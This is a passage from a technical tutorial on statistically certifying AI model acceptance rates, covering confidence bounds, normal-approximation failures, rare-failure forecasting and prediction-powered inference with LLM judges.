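The exact bound does not apply to scores on a scale, because there is no single distribution that such scores must follow. Hoeffding's bound does apply, but its margin is the same whether the scores are scattered or nearly identical. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced the worst-case variance with the sample variance $V$:

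$$L=\hat G-\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7\log(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

This empirical Bernstein bound also requires independent values between 0 and 1. Its last term accounts for estimating the variance from the same data, and lowers the bound by 2.2 points at 400 labels. For accept/reject labels, this reduction usually outweighs the benefit of using the variance. In the running example the bound is 0.670, which is lower than Hoeffding's. At this sample size, it exceeds Hoeffding's only when raters accept more than about 91% of responses.

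Suppose instead that raters score responses from 1 to 7, and that half of the 400 scores are 5 and half are 6. When the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their average is again 0.75, but their variance is only 0.007. The empirical Bernstein margin is now 3.3 points and Hoeffding's is still 6.1.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas do better by treating the problem as a series of bets. To test whether the true average could be as low as $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that it is higher. Before seeing each label, the gambler chooses a stake $\lambda_i$ between 0 and $1/m$, using only the earlier labels. After $n$ labels the gambler's wealth is

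$$W_n(m)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_i\,(X_i-m)\big) .$$

If the true average is $m$, every bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the gambler ends with at least $1/\delta$ units (20 at the 5% level) is then at most $\delta$. So the developer rules out every $m$ at which the wealth reaches 20, and $L$ is the lowest remaining value. The method assumes that values lie between 0 and 1 and that each has expected value $G$ given the earlier ones. The second assumption is slightly weaker than independence.

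The guarantee holds for any staking rule, but a poor rule wins little money. For a fixed sample size, the rule that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend becomes, in a one-sided version,

$$\lambda_i=\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n\,\hat\sigma^2_{i-1}}},\ \frac{c}{m}\right\},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{i-1}$ is a running estimate of the variance and $c$, typically 1/2 or 3/4, is the largest share of the gambler's wealth at risk in one bet. The stakes therefore grow when the scores turn out to be consistent. For the scores of 5 and 6, with $c=3/4$, the lower bound rises to about 0.739, which is only 1.1 points below the average.

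For the accept/reject labels, the rule gives a stake of about 0.28. At $m=0.70$, each acceptance multiplies the wealth by 1.084 and each rejection by 0.804. After 300 acceptances and 100 rejections, the gambler has about 11 units, short of the 20 needed to rule out 70%, so the bound is slightly lower, at 0.695.

| Method | Requires | 300 of 400 accepted | Half 5s, half 6s (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
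| Hoeffding | independent values from 0 to 1 | 0.689 | 0.689 |
| Empirical Bernstein | the same | 0.670 | 0.717 |
| Betting, wealth after the last label | values from 0 to 1 with a constant expected value | 0.695 | 0.739 |
| Exact binomial | independent accept/reject labels | 0.712 | does not apply |

The exact binomial bound is the natural choice for accept/reject labels, and betting is the natural choice for scores. Hoeffding's bound is mainly useful for quick calculations and proofs. According to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), Hoeffding's bound and Bernstein-type intervals are special cases of betting. Hoeffding's version multiplies the gambler's wealth by $e^{\lambda(X_i-m)-\lambda^2/8}$ for each label. The average of this factor is generally below 1 even when $m$ is the true value, so the gambler faces unfavourable odds.

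### Choosing the method before seeing the labels

A developer who computes every bound and reports the highest can break the guarantee. Each method is wrong on at most 5% of samples, but different methods may be wrong on different samples, so the highest of $k$ bounds could be wrong on up to $5k$% of them. Switching from Hoeffding to the exact binomial bound is one of the few safe switches, because the exact bound is never the lower of the two.

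The betting bound is a good example, because the developer can vary it without changing the formula. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest ruling out $m$ if the wealth reached $1/\delta$ at any point, even if the gambler later lost the money. This rule is valid and makes early stopping possible, but its result depends on the order of the labels. With a constant stake of 0.28, roughly half of all orderings of the same 400 labels would take the wealth at $m = 70\%$ past 20 at some point, so someone who could reshuffle the labels would soon find an ordering that passes.

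The developer should therefore add the formula, the staking rule and the order of the labels to the written claim before anyone sees a label. If the labels are independent, the developer can instead make the result independent of their order by averaging the final wealth over many random orderings. A developer who is undecided between two methods can safely run each at $\delta/2$ and report the better result. The exact binomial bound at 2.5% is 0.705, so the model would still pass.

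### When the normal approximation fails

Most published error bars use none of these methods. They rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent labels is approximately normally distributed. For a one-sided bound at the 5% level this gives

$$L=\hat G-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat G(1-\hat G)}{n}} ,$$

or 0.714 in the running example, very close to the exact figure. But the formula estimates the uncertainty from the sample, and a sample with few rejections makes the uncertainty look too small. If raters accept all 400 responses, the standard error is zero and the formula certifies a rate of 100%. A model that fails once in 200 responses has a 13% chance of producing such a sample, so its certificate would be false 13% of the time instead of 5%.

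The error does not shrink steadily with more data. Brown and colleagues calculated the coverage of the usual two-sided 95% interval, which is how often it contains the true rate. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 observations and drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because an interval based on a single success extends up to about $2.96/n$, which falls just below 0.5% at 592 observations. Every sample with exactly one success, about 15% of all samples, then gives an interval that misses the true rate.

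Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the CLT approximation at the sizes of specialised AI benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each, simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time.

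They also simulated clustered questions. The clustered standard errors that Miller recommends did not give correct coverage in small sets. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters did.

For a single model and independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval over the exact binomial interval, which is wider than necessary on average. The Wilson interval uses the normal approximation but computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. The Bayesian interval starts by assuming that all rates are equally likely and takes quantiles of a Beta distribution with parameters $1+x$ and $1+n-x$. One-sided versions of both give about 0.713 in the running example.

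The developer has one model with one true rate, so an average over possible rates is the wrong standard for a certificate. The main simulations also favour the Bayesian interval, because they draw the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian interval generally still did no worse than the normal approximation. The one-sided Wilson bound can be wrong up to about 6.7% of the time when nearly all responses are acceptable. Here the exact bound is only a tenth of a point looser, which seems reasonable for a guarantee that holds at every true rate.

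Arawjo later found that Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian procedure for comparing two models on the same questions deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the normal approximation becomes safe, because that size depends on the unknown true rate.

### Planning the number of labels

A developer who plans to use the exact binomial bound can estimate beforehand how many labels the claim will take. If the threshold is $t$ and the true rate is $G$, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

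$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{t(1-t)}+0.84\sqrt{G(1-G)}}{G-t}\right)^2 .$$

The first term in the numerator keeps false certificates at 5%, and the second gives a good model an 80% chance of passing. (The normal approximation is harmless here, because an error in it would affect the budget and not the validity of the certificate.) For a threshold of 70%:

| True acceptance rate | Labels for an 80% chance of passing |
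|---|---|
| 80% | 120 |
| 75% | 500 |
| 73% | 1,400 |
| 72% | 3,200 |
| 71% | 12,900 |

Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. Hoeffding's bound is looser, so certifying a model with a true rate of 75% would take about 1,000 labels instead of 500 for the same chance of success.

The budget depends on the true rate, which is unknown. A pilot study of 50 labels has a standard error of about 6 points, which is too large to distinguish a model that needs 120 labels from one that needs 3,200. The developer can more sensibly set the budget by deciding which models the test should be able to pass. If the developer can accept a model at 72% failing the test, but not one at 75%, the budget is 500 labels. When several prompts come from one source, the developer also has to plan how many sources to include, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*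 (2026) argues.

### Rare failures

An acceptance rate says little about the worst responses. Suppose that none of the 100 rejected responses in the sample did serious harm. They were merely vague or too long. The developer has then seen no grave failures in 400 responses and might want to certify that they are rare. If the true rate of grave failures is $q$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ labels is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the exact upper bound

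$$q\le 1-\delta^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}\quad\text{for }\delta=0.05 .$$

If none of 400 labels shows a grave failure, the upper bound on the grave failure rate is 0.75%. For a model that gives a million responses a day, the labels are therefore compatible with almost 7,500 grave failures daily. A model that fails gravely once in a thousand responses has a two-in-three chance of showing no such failure in 400 labels. The certificate of 71% acceptance would be correct at either failure rate.

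Closing this gap by direct labelling would take an impractical number of labels. A bound of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 labels with no grave failures, and a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million. At one minute per label, 3 million labels would take one full-time rater about 25 years. The model also has to be much safer than the bound to be likely to pass. For a 90% chance of no failures in 30,000 labels, it must fail no more than about once in 285,000 responses. One failure among the 30,000 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000.

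Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is more informative than a single good or bad response, and it can be measurable even when it is small. The risk in a large deployment often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method forecasts how high those probabilities will be among many more prompts than the developer has tested.

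It converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Results from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, suggest that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ becomes a straight line at high scores:

$$\log\Pr(\text{score}>\psi)\approx a\psi+b .$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. To forecast the worst of 100,000 prompts, they read off the score that one prompt in 100,000 should exceed.

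In their main experiments, they generated prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores.

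Those experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a developer can compute directly from the model. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for telltale keywords. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

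The method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data. A test set without any example of the most dangerous kind of prompt could produce a good fit and a badly wrong forecast. The method also assumes that users send prompts from the same distribution as the test set, which fails if attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, though they expect the method to extend further. The forecasts are useful as warnings, but they have no error level $\delta$ and so cannot serve as certificates.

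Other methods oversample rare failures and then correct for the oversampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weights each harmful one by the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the unsafe one. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. People could label 500 responses, but these cover only one prompt. The unsafe version must also be able to produce every harmful response the real model might give, because the estimate omits any kind of harm that never appears in the sample.

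In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of using a second one, and periodically shift effort toward unfinished responses whose internal representations suggest that a failure is coming. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might consist of six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates that accounts for both underestimates, which can hide a real danger, and overestimates, which can send auditors after the wrong problem.

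## Adding many judge scores to few human labels

Human labels are expensive, but a judge can score thousands of responses for little money. Suppose the developer in the running example has a judge score 10,000 other responses from the fine-tuned model, and the judge accepts 82%. Treating these scores as human labels would give a lower bound of about 81% on the judge's acceptance rate, not on people's. On the 400 responses with human labels, the judge accepts 81% and people accept 75%, so the judge appears to be about 6 points too lenient. Scoring another million responses would measure the judge's acceptance rate more precisely but would not reduce this error.

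A high rate of agreement does not rule out such errors. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with people on a share $A$ of responses, its acceptance rate can be off by up to $1-A$. The judge in the example agrees with people on 88% of responses, so its error could be as large as 12 points. Raw scores can even rank models backwards. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions and are scored against the judge's answers, and every model is right wherever the judge is right. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where a correct answer counts as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score.

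### The correction term

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the human labels to measure the judge's error and then removes it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions. Let $X_i$ be the gold label of response $i$ and $J_i$ the judge's score for it. The first $n$ responses have both, and a further $N$ have only the judge's score. The estimate of the gold reward is

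$$\hat G_{\rm PPI}=\frac1N\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N}J_i+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(X_i-J_i).$$

The estimate is the judge's average score over the many responses plus a correction term. The correction term is the average, over the labelled responses, of the gold label minus the judge's score. If the judge is too lenient, the correction term is negative and lowers the estimate.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the judge is. The first part has expected value $\mathbb{E}[J]$, the judge's average over the whole prompt population, and the second has expected value $\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[J]$. Their sum is $\mathbb{E}[X]$, which is the gold reward $G$.

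The cancellation requires both sets of responses to come from the same population, so the labelled ones must be a random sample of the fine-tuned model's own responses. A correction measured on another model may not carry over, because training can change the judge's errors. The developer must also finalize the judge before using the labels. Arawjo warns that even an informal adjustment, such as rewording the judge's instructions after looking at disagreements, fits the judge to the labelled responses and makes its errors look smaller than they are. Any tuning therefore needs a separate set of labels.

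Since the two parts come from different responses, their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat G_{\rm PPI})=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(J)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X-J)}{n}.$$

The first term almost vanishes when $N$ is large. The second depends on how much the judge's error varies across responses, so a constant error adds nothing to it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the exact variance for accept/reject labels at any sample size. For these labels, $\mathrm{Var}(X-J)$ is the rate at which judge and human disagree minus the square of the judge's average error.

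With labels alone, the variance would be $\mathrm{Var}(X)/n$. PPI can have a higher variance, because a judge that accepts and rejects at random adds noise to the correction term. Even with unlimited judge scores, PPI reduces the variance only if the covariance between labels and scores is more than half the variance of the scores.

### Giving the judge a weight

A poor judge should count for less. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the judge's contribution by a weight $\lambda$ (unrelated to the gambler's stakes in the previous section):

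$$\hat G_\lambda=\hat G+\lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N}J_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i\right).$$

Here $\hat G$ is the average human label. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. The bracket is the judge's average score on the unlabelled responses minus its average on the labelled ones. If this difference is positive, the labelled sample probably contains more than its share of bad responses, and the formula raises the human average to compensate. The bracket has an expected value of zero, so any weight chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased.

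The variance is a quadratic function of the weight:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat G_\lambda)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)-2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,J)}{n}+\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(J)\left(\frac1n+\frac1N\right).$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the best weight,

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,J)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(J)},$$

and substituting this back gives the smallest variance that any weight can achieve,

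$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat G_{\lambda^*})=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{n}\left(1-\frac{R^2}{1+n/N}\right),$$

where $R$ is the correlation between human labels and judge scores. This is never larger than the variance from labels alone. In practice, the developer doesn't know $\lambda^*$ and has to estimate it from the labelled responses.

Both formulas are older than language models. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, notes that survey statisticians have used the plain version since the 1970s as the difference estimator, and that the weighted version is their generalised regression estimator. A survey might measure a few households carefully and adjust the result with census records that cover every household. People who run simulations call the same idea a control variate, a quantity with a known average that rises and falls with the one they want to estimate. The original PPI paper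 acknowledges the link to survey sampling. Its contribution is more in extending the method to other targets, such as medians and regression coefficients, and in treating the predictor as a black box.

### The running example with a judge

The judge and the human raters compare as follows on the 400 labelled responses:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human accepts | 288 | 12 | 300 |
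| Human rejects | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Total | 324 | 76 | 400 |

The correction term is $(12-36)/400=-0.06$, so the plain estimate is $0.82-0.06=0.76$. Judge and human disagree on 12% of responses, which makes the variance of their difference $0.12-0.06^2=0.1164$. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1164}{400}+\frac{0.82\times0.18}{10{,}000}}\approx0.0175,$$

and the normal approximation gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of $0.76-1.645\times0.0175\approx0.731$.

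For the weighted version, the covariance is $0.72-0.75\times0.81=0.1125$, and the best weight comes to about 0.73. The estimate is then $0.75+0.73\times(0.82-0.81)\approx0.757$.

| Method | Estimate | Lower bound (normal approximation) | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.750 | 0.714 | 400 |
| Plain PPI | 0.760 | 0.731 | 613 |
| Weighted PPI | 0.757 | 0.730 | 692 |

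The weighted version is more precise, but its bound is slightly lower because chance raised the plain estimate more. The judge happened to accept a slightly larger share of the unlabelled responses than of the labelled ones, which added one point to the plain estimate and 0.7 points to the weighted one. That accounts for more than half of the improvement over labels alone. If the judge had accepted 80% of the 10,000 responses instead of 82%, the plain bound would have been 0.711, slightly lower than with labels alone. This is another reason to choose the method beforehand.

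The lasting benefit of the weighted version is a smaller margin, 2.7 points instead of 3.6. For a model with a true rate of 75%, this raises the chance of passing from about 70% to about 90%, if the normal approximation is good enough.

### Why more judge scores stop helping

Suppose the developer could collect unlimited judge scores. The factor $1+n/N$ would shrink to 1, and the judge would multiply the effective sample size by

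$$\frac{1}{1-R^2}.$$

In the running example, $R^2$ is 0.44, so the ceiling is 1.78, equivalent to 712 human labels. The first 10,000 judge scores give the equivalent of 692. After that, only more human labels or a better judge can make much difference.

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased formula can give a more precise estimate from the same data than the weighted estimate with the best $\lambda$, if both labels and scores are accept/reject and the formula treats the judge as a black box. They use the Cramér–Rao bound, which limits the precision of any unbiased estimate based on the information in the data. The weighted estimate with the best $\lambda$ reaches that limit exactly.

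They then bound the correlation for the case where the evaluated model is at least as good as its judge, meaning that the judge gives wrong verdicts at least as often as the model gives bad responses. Let $b$ be the model's true acceptance rate and $A$ the rate at which judge and human agree. If $0.5\le A\le b$, then $R^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the effective sample size.

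A short proof starts with $p$, the probability that a response deserves acceptance given the judge's verdict. This takes one value when the judge accepts and another when it rejects. The share of the labels' variance that the verdict leaves unexplained is

$$1-R^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{b(1-b)}.$$

Now imagine someone who sees only the judge's verdict and guesses "accept" with probability $p$. The guess matches the human label with probability $\mathbb{E}[p^2+(1-p)^2]=1-2\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$. Dorner and colleagues show that if $A$ is between 0.5 and $b$, this probability is at most $b$ as well. So $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ is at least $(1-b)/2$, and

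$$1-R^2\ \ge\ \frac{(1-b)/2}{b(1-b)}=\frac{1}{2b}\ \ge\ \frac12 .$$

For example, suppose a model's true acceptance rate is 95% and a judge catches every bad response but also wrongly rejects 5% of all responses. The judge agrees with people 95% of the time, but half of its rejections are mistakes, so adding its scores is equivalent to having only 1.9 times as many human labels.

A judge can agree with people often and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. For example, a judge that accepts 95% of this model's responses at random would agree with people 90.5% of the time and have no average error. But it would save no labels, because its scores would have zero correlation with the human ones.

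The running example does not meet the condition, because the judge is wrong on 12% of responses and the model fails on 25%. A more general version of the theorem covers such cases. If the judge makes at least $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model, for some $\varepsilon$ up to 1, the ceiling is $2/\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.48, so the ceiling is about 4.2. The actual factor is only 1.78, so the general ceiling can be loose, and the developer should calculate the correlation instead.

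### What judges save in practice

Dorner and colleagues measured the largest possible savings on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used the judge's answers in place of the answer key. The savings factor stayed below two in every case except one, when leading models of the time judged the much weaker LLaMA-2-7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker LLaMA-3-70B, although the theorem does not guarantee this. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot responses, they tested GPT-4 as the judge of six models. The factor came close to two for some models but never reached it.

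They also found in earlier studies that PPI rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50% and never doubled it. The automatic metrics available in 2018 had saved only about 10%.

These judges are old, but the theorem still applies to a better judge if the models it evaluates have improved as much. Agreement with human preferences also remains modest in newer work. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If both the people and the judge chose each side about half the time, this corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.13, which would multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1.16. A judge may therefore help a developer much less in certifying a win rate than in certifying an acceptance rate.

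Judge scores can save more human labels when judging a response is much easier than producing it, as when a judge only has to check whether a program runs. They can also save more when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge, or when a strong model judges a much weaker one.

Graded scores, which express a judge's confidence instead of a bare verdict, also help. When Dorner and colleagues used the probabilities that their judge, Llama-3.1-405B, assigned to each answer, the savings increased for every model they tested. The savings slightly exceeded a factor of two for LLaMA-3-70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger. A slightly weaker form of the theorem applies to graded scores, covering PPI but not every unbiased estimate.

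Another option is stratified PPI, which calculates a separate correction and weight for each category of prompt and combines the results according to each category's share of the population. A judge that is weaker than the model overall may be stronger in some categories. Dorner and colleagues looked for this in MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor was below two in every subject. When Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in 6 of the 57. These figures exclude the benefit of stratification itself, which a developer can get without a judge. According to Mozer, survey statisticians already have methods for deciding how many labels to collect in each category. Generally, a category should get more labels when the judge's errors vary more there.

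A developer who wants to make claims about individual categories needs a separate correction for each one. Suppose half of the prompts are about coding and half ask for advice, and the judge overrates advice by 12 points but is accurate on coding. A single correction of −6 points is right for the overall score, but it makes coding look 6 points worse than it is and advice 6 points better. More labels would not fix this, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the same average error.

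### Estimating the weight from few labels

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe PPI++ as always improving on labels alone. Their claim applies to large samples, where the error in estimating the weight becomes negligible. With few labels, the estimated weight can be far from the best one. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out when this error outweighs the benefit of the judge's scores.

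They compare two ways of estimating the weight. The single-sample version uses all the labels twice, once for the weight and once for the average. The cross-fit version splits the labels into halves, estimates the weight on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. For normally distributed labels and scores, and with unlimited judge scores, PPI++ has a smaller variance than labels alone only if

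$$|R|>\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}\quad\text{(single-sample)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad |R|>\frac{1}{\sqrt{n/2-2}}\quad\text{(cross-fit)}.$$

With 20 labels, the correlation has to exceed 0.24 or 0.35. With 400 labels, the thresholds fall to 0.05 and 0.07, and the judge's correlation of 0.66 in the running example is far above both. Even if the judge's scores were pure noise, the cross-fit version would increase the variance by only 0.5% at 400 labels, compared with 11% at 20.

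For other distributions, Mani and colleagues derive an exact formula for the cross-fit version, which shows that PPI++ does worse than labels alone whenever the expected squared error in estimating the covariance is larger than the squared covariance. Real data can be less favourable than the normal case suggests. They tested the method on data from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, where the correlation between predictions and true values was 0.81. The single-sample version improved on labels alone only from about 10 labels, and the cross-fit version only from about 20, whereas the formulas for normal data imply a benefit from fewer than 10.

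The single-sample version has a more serious problem for certification. Its usual standard error is calculated as if the weight had been known in advance rather than estimated, so its intervals are always narrower than those from labels alone, even when the estimate is less precise. On the AlphaFold data with 20 labels, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the intervals from either the cross-fit version or labels alone.

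The estimate is also biased, because the same chance variation affects both the weight and the average. With the judge in the running example, their formula gives an upward bias of about 0.1 percentage points at 400 labels and 2.4 points at 20. An upward bias is dangerous because it makes the model look better than it is. The cross-fit version removes the bias, as does fixing the weight in advance, perhaps from a pilot study with its own labels. The fixed weight does not need to be very accurate, because the variance changes slowly near the best weight.

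### High agreement and false findings

Many researchers skip the correction if their judge agrees well with people. They label a small sample, report a high agreement score and run ordinary statistical tests on the judge's raw scores. Arawjo tested this practice with simulations in the study that introduced evalstats, a Python package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulated conditions did not differ in true quality, so every significant result was a false positive.

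For ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, false positives were most common when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". The false positive rate fell to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because a systematic bias is easier to mistake for a real effect when the judge's scores contain little random noise. For accept/reject data, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a biased judge could still produce false positives about 37% of the time with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.81.

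A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. In one of Arawjo's simulated examples, a new system prompt made a model's feedback better and shorter, but the judge preferred long responses. On 60 items, the difference in raw scores was −0.08 points on a 25-point scale. After a correction based on 15 human-labelled items per version, the new prompt scored 1.43 points higher, close to the true difference of 1.5. The judge's agreement score was 0.83, which would normally reassure a developer.

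Arawjo recommends applying the correction however closely the judge agrees with the human labels, and gives rules of thumb for whether to use a judge at all. An $R^2$ of at least 0.4 is a sensible minimum, since using the judge is then about as good as having 50% more human labels. Below 0.2, the developer may as well drop the judge. For accept/reject data, these thresholds correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43, so the judge in the running example, with a kappa of 0.65, is just above the minimum. Arawjo also suggests at least 30 human labels for each model or condition, and evalstats reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15.

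A judge can pass these rules about usefulness and still give an unreliable bound. The normal approximation fails when disagreements are rare, just as it does when acceptance rates are near 100%. If the judge and human had agreed on all 400 labelled responses, the formula would give the same bound as for a perfect judge. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented responses to the labelled set, one that the judge wrongly accepts and one that it wrongly rejects.

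### A certificate without the normal approximation

The bounds of 0.731 and 0.730 are approximate. To get a certificate with a proven error level, the developer can bound the two parts of the PPI estimate separately. The gold reward is $\mathbb{E}[J]+\mathbb{E}[X-J]$. If the lower bounds on these two terms fail with probability at most $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, their sum fails with probability at most $\delta_1+\delta_2$. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a general version of this in their original paper, without assuming anything about the judge's accuracy.

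The developer might allow a 0.5% chance of error for the judge's average and 4.5% for the correction term. The judge's verdicts are binary, so the exact binomial bound applies. With 8,200 acceptances out of 10,000, the judge's true acceptance rate is at least 0.810. The correction term is harder to bound because each difference can be −1, 0 or 1. This is twice as wide a range as the labels have, so Hoeffding's margin doubles to about 12 points and the certificate falls to 0.625.

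The betting method does much better because it exploits the fact that most of the differences are zero. With the staking rule from the previous section, it bounds the correction term at about −0.105, and the certificate is $0.810-0.105=0.705$. This passes the threshold, but the exact binomial bound from the human labels alone was higher, at 0.712, so under a strict guarantee the developer would have done better without the judge.

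The judge's advantage disappears because the two parts' margins of 1.0 and 4.5 points now add up, and because the exact binomial bound is unusually tight for accept/reject labels. The developer can recover some of the loss by fixing the weight at 0.7 in advance, which raises the certificate to about 0.707. With 100,000 judge scores instead of 10,000 and the same 82% acceptance rate, the unweighted certificate would be about 0.712, equal to the one from labels alone.

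Even a far better judge would add little at this sample size. Suppose the judge disagreed with people on only 20 of the 400 responses, wrongly accepting 14 and wrongly rejecting 6, and accepted 77% of 100,000 other responses. By the correlation formula, this judge could make the 400 labels as informative as nearly four times as many, but the strict certificate would still be only about 0.715. A judge is more useful for graded scores, where the developer would need a method such as betting even without a judge.

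The calculation is simpler if the claim concerns a fixed list of responses, such as those the model has already given to users. Once the judge has scored the whole list, the average judge score is known, so the developer has to bound only the correction term and can use the full 5% error for that bound. For the 10,400 responses in the example, this gives a certificate of about 0.715. It would apply only to those responses, however, whereas the release rule concerns the model's responses in general.

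The example assumes that the developer decides on 400 labels at the start. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that uses PPI to evaluate AI also fixes the sampling scheme in advance, though newer versions of PPI use earlier results to help choose which labels to collect next.

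## Why the judge must be checked on the fine-tuned model itself

The 400 human labels in the running example are for the fine-tuned model's own responses, so the correction term measures the judge's errors on that model. Developers often have many more labels from earlier work. Suppose they have 5,000 for the reference model's responses, and the judge has scored the same responses. Applying the judge's error rates from that larger set to the fine-tuned model would be unsafe, because training favours responses that the proxy reward overrates, and a judge that resembles the proxy overrates many of the same ones.

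### Correcting with the judge's error rates

The usual formula for reusing error rates comes from medicine. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen showed how to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Two numbers describe the test, or in this case the judge. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of good responses that it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of bad responses that it rejects. If people would accept a share $G$ of the responses, the judge accepts

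$$p=G\,q_1+(1-G)(1-q_0).$$

Solving for $G$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\hat G_{\rm RG}=\frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{D},\qquad D=\hat q_1-(1-\hat q_0).$$

Statisticians call $D$ Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality.

In the running example, the judge accepts 288 of the 300 good responses and rejects 64 of the 100 bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.96 and its specificity is 0.64. It accepts 82% of the other 10,000 responses. The corrected rate is $0.46/0.60\approx0.767$.

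Prediction-powered inference gave 0.757 with the best weight. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the Rogan–Gladen estimate equals the prediction-powered estimate with the weight set to $1/D$. Here $1/D$ is 1.67, and because this is larger than the best weight of 0.73, it adds noise. The standard error of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is about 0.024, compared with 0.022 for the human labels alone and 0.016 for the best weight, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge than to use the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

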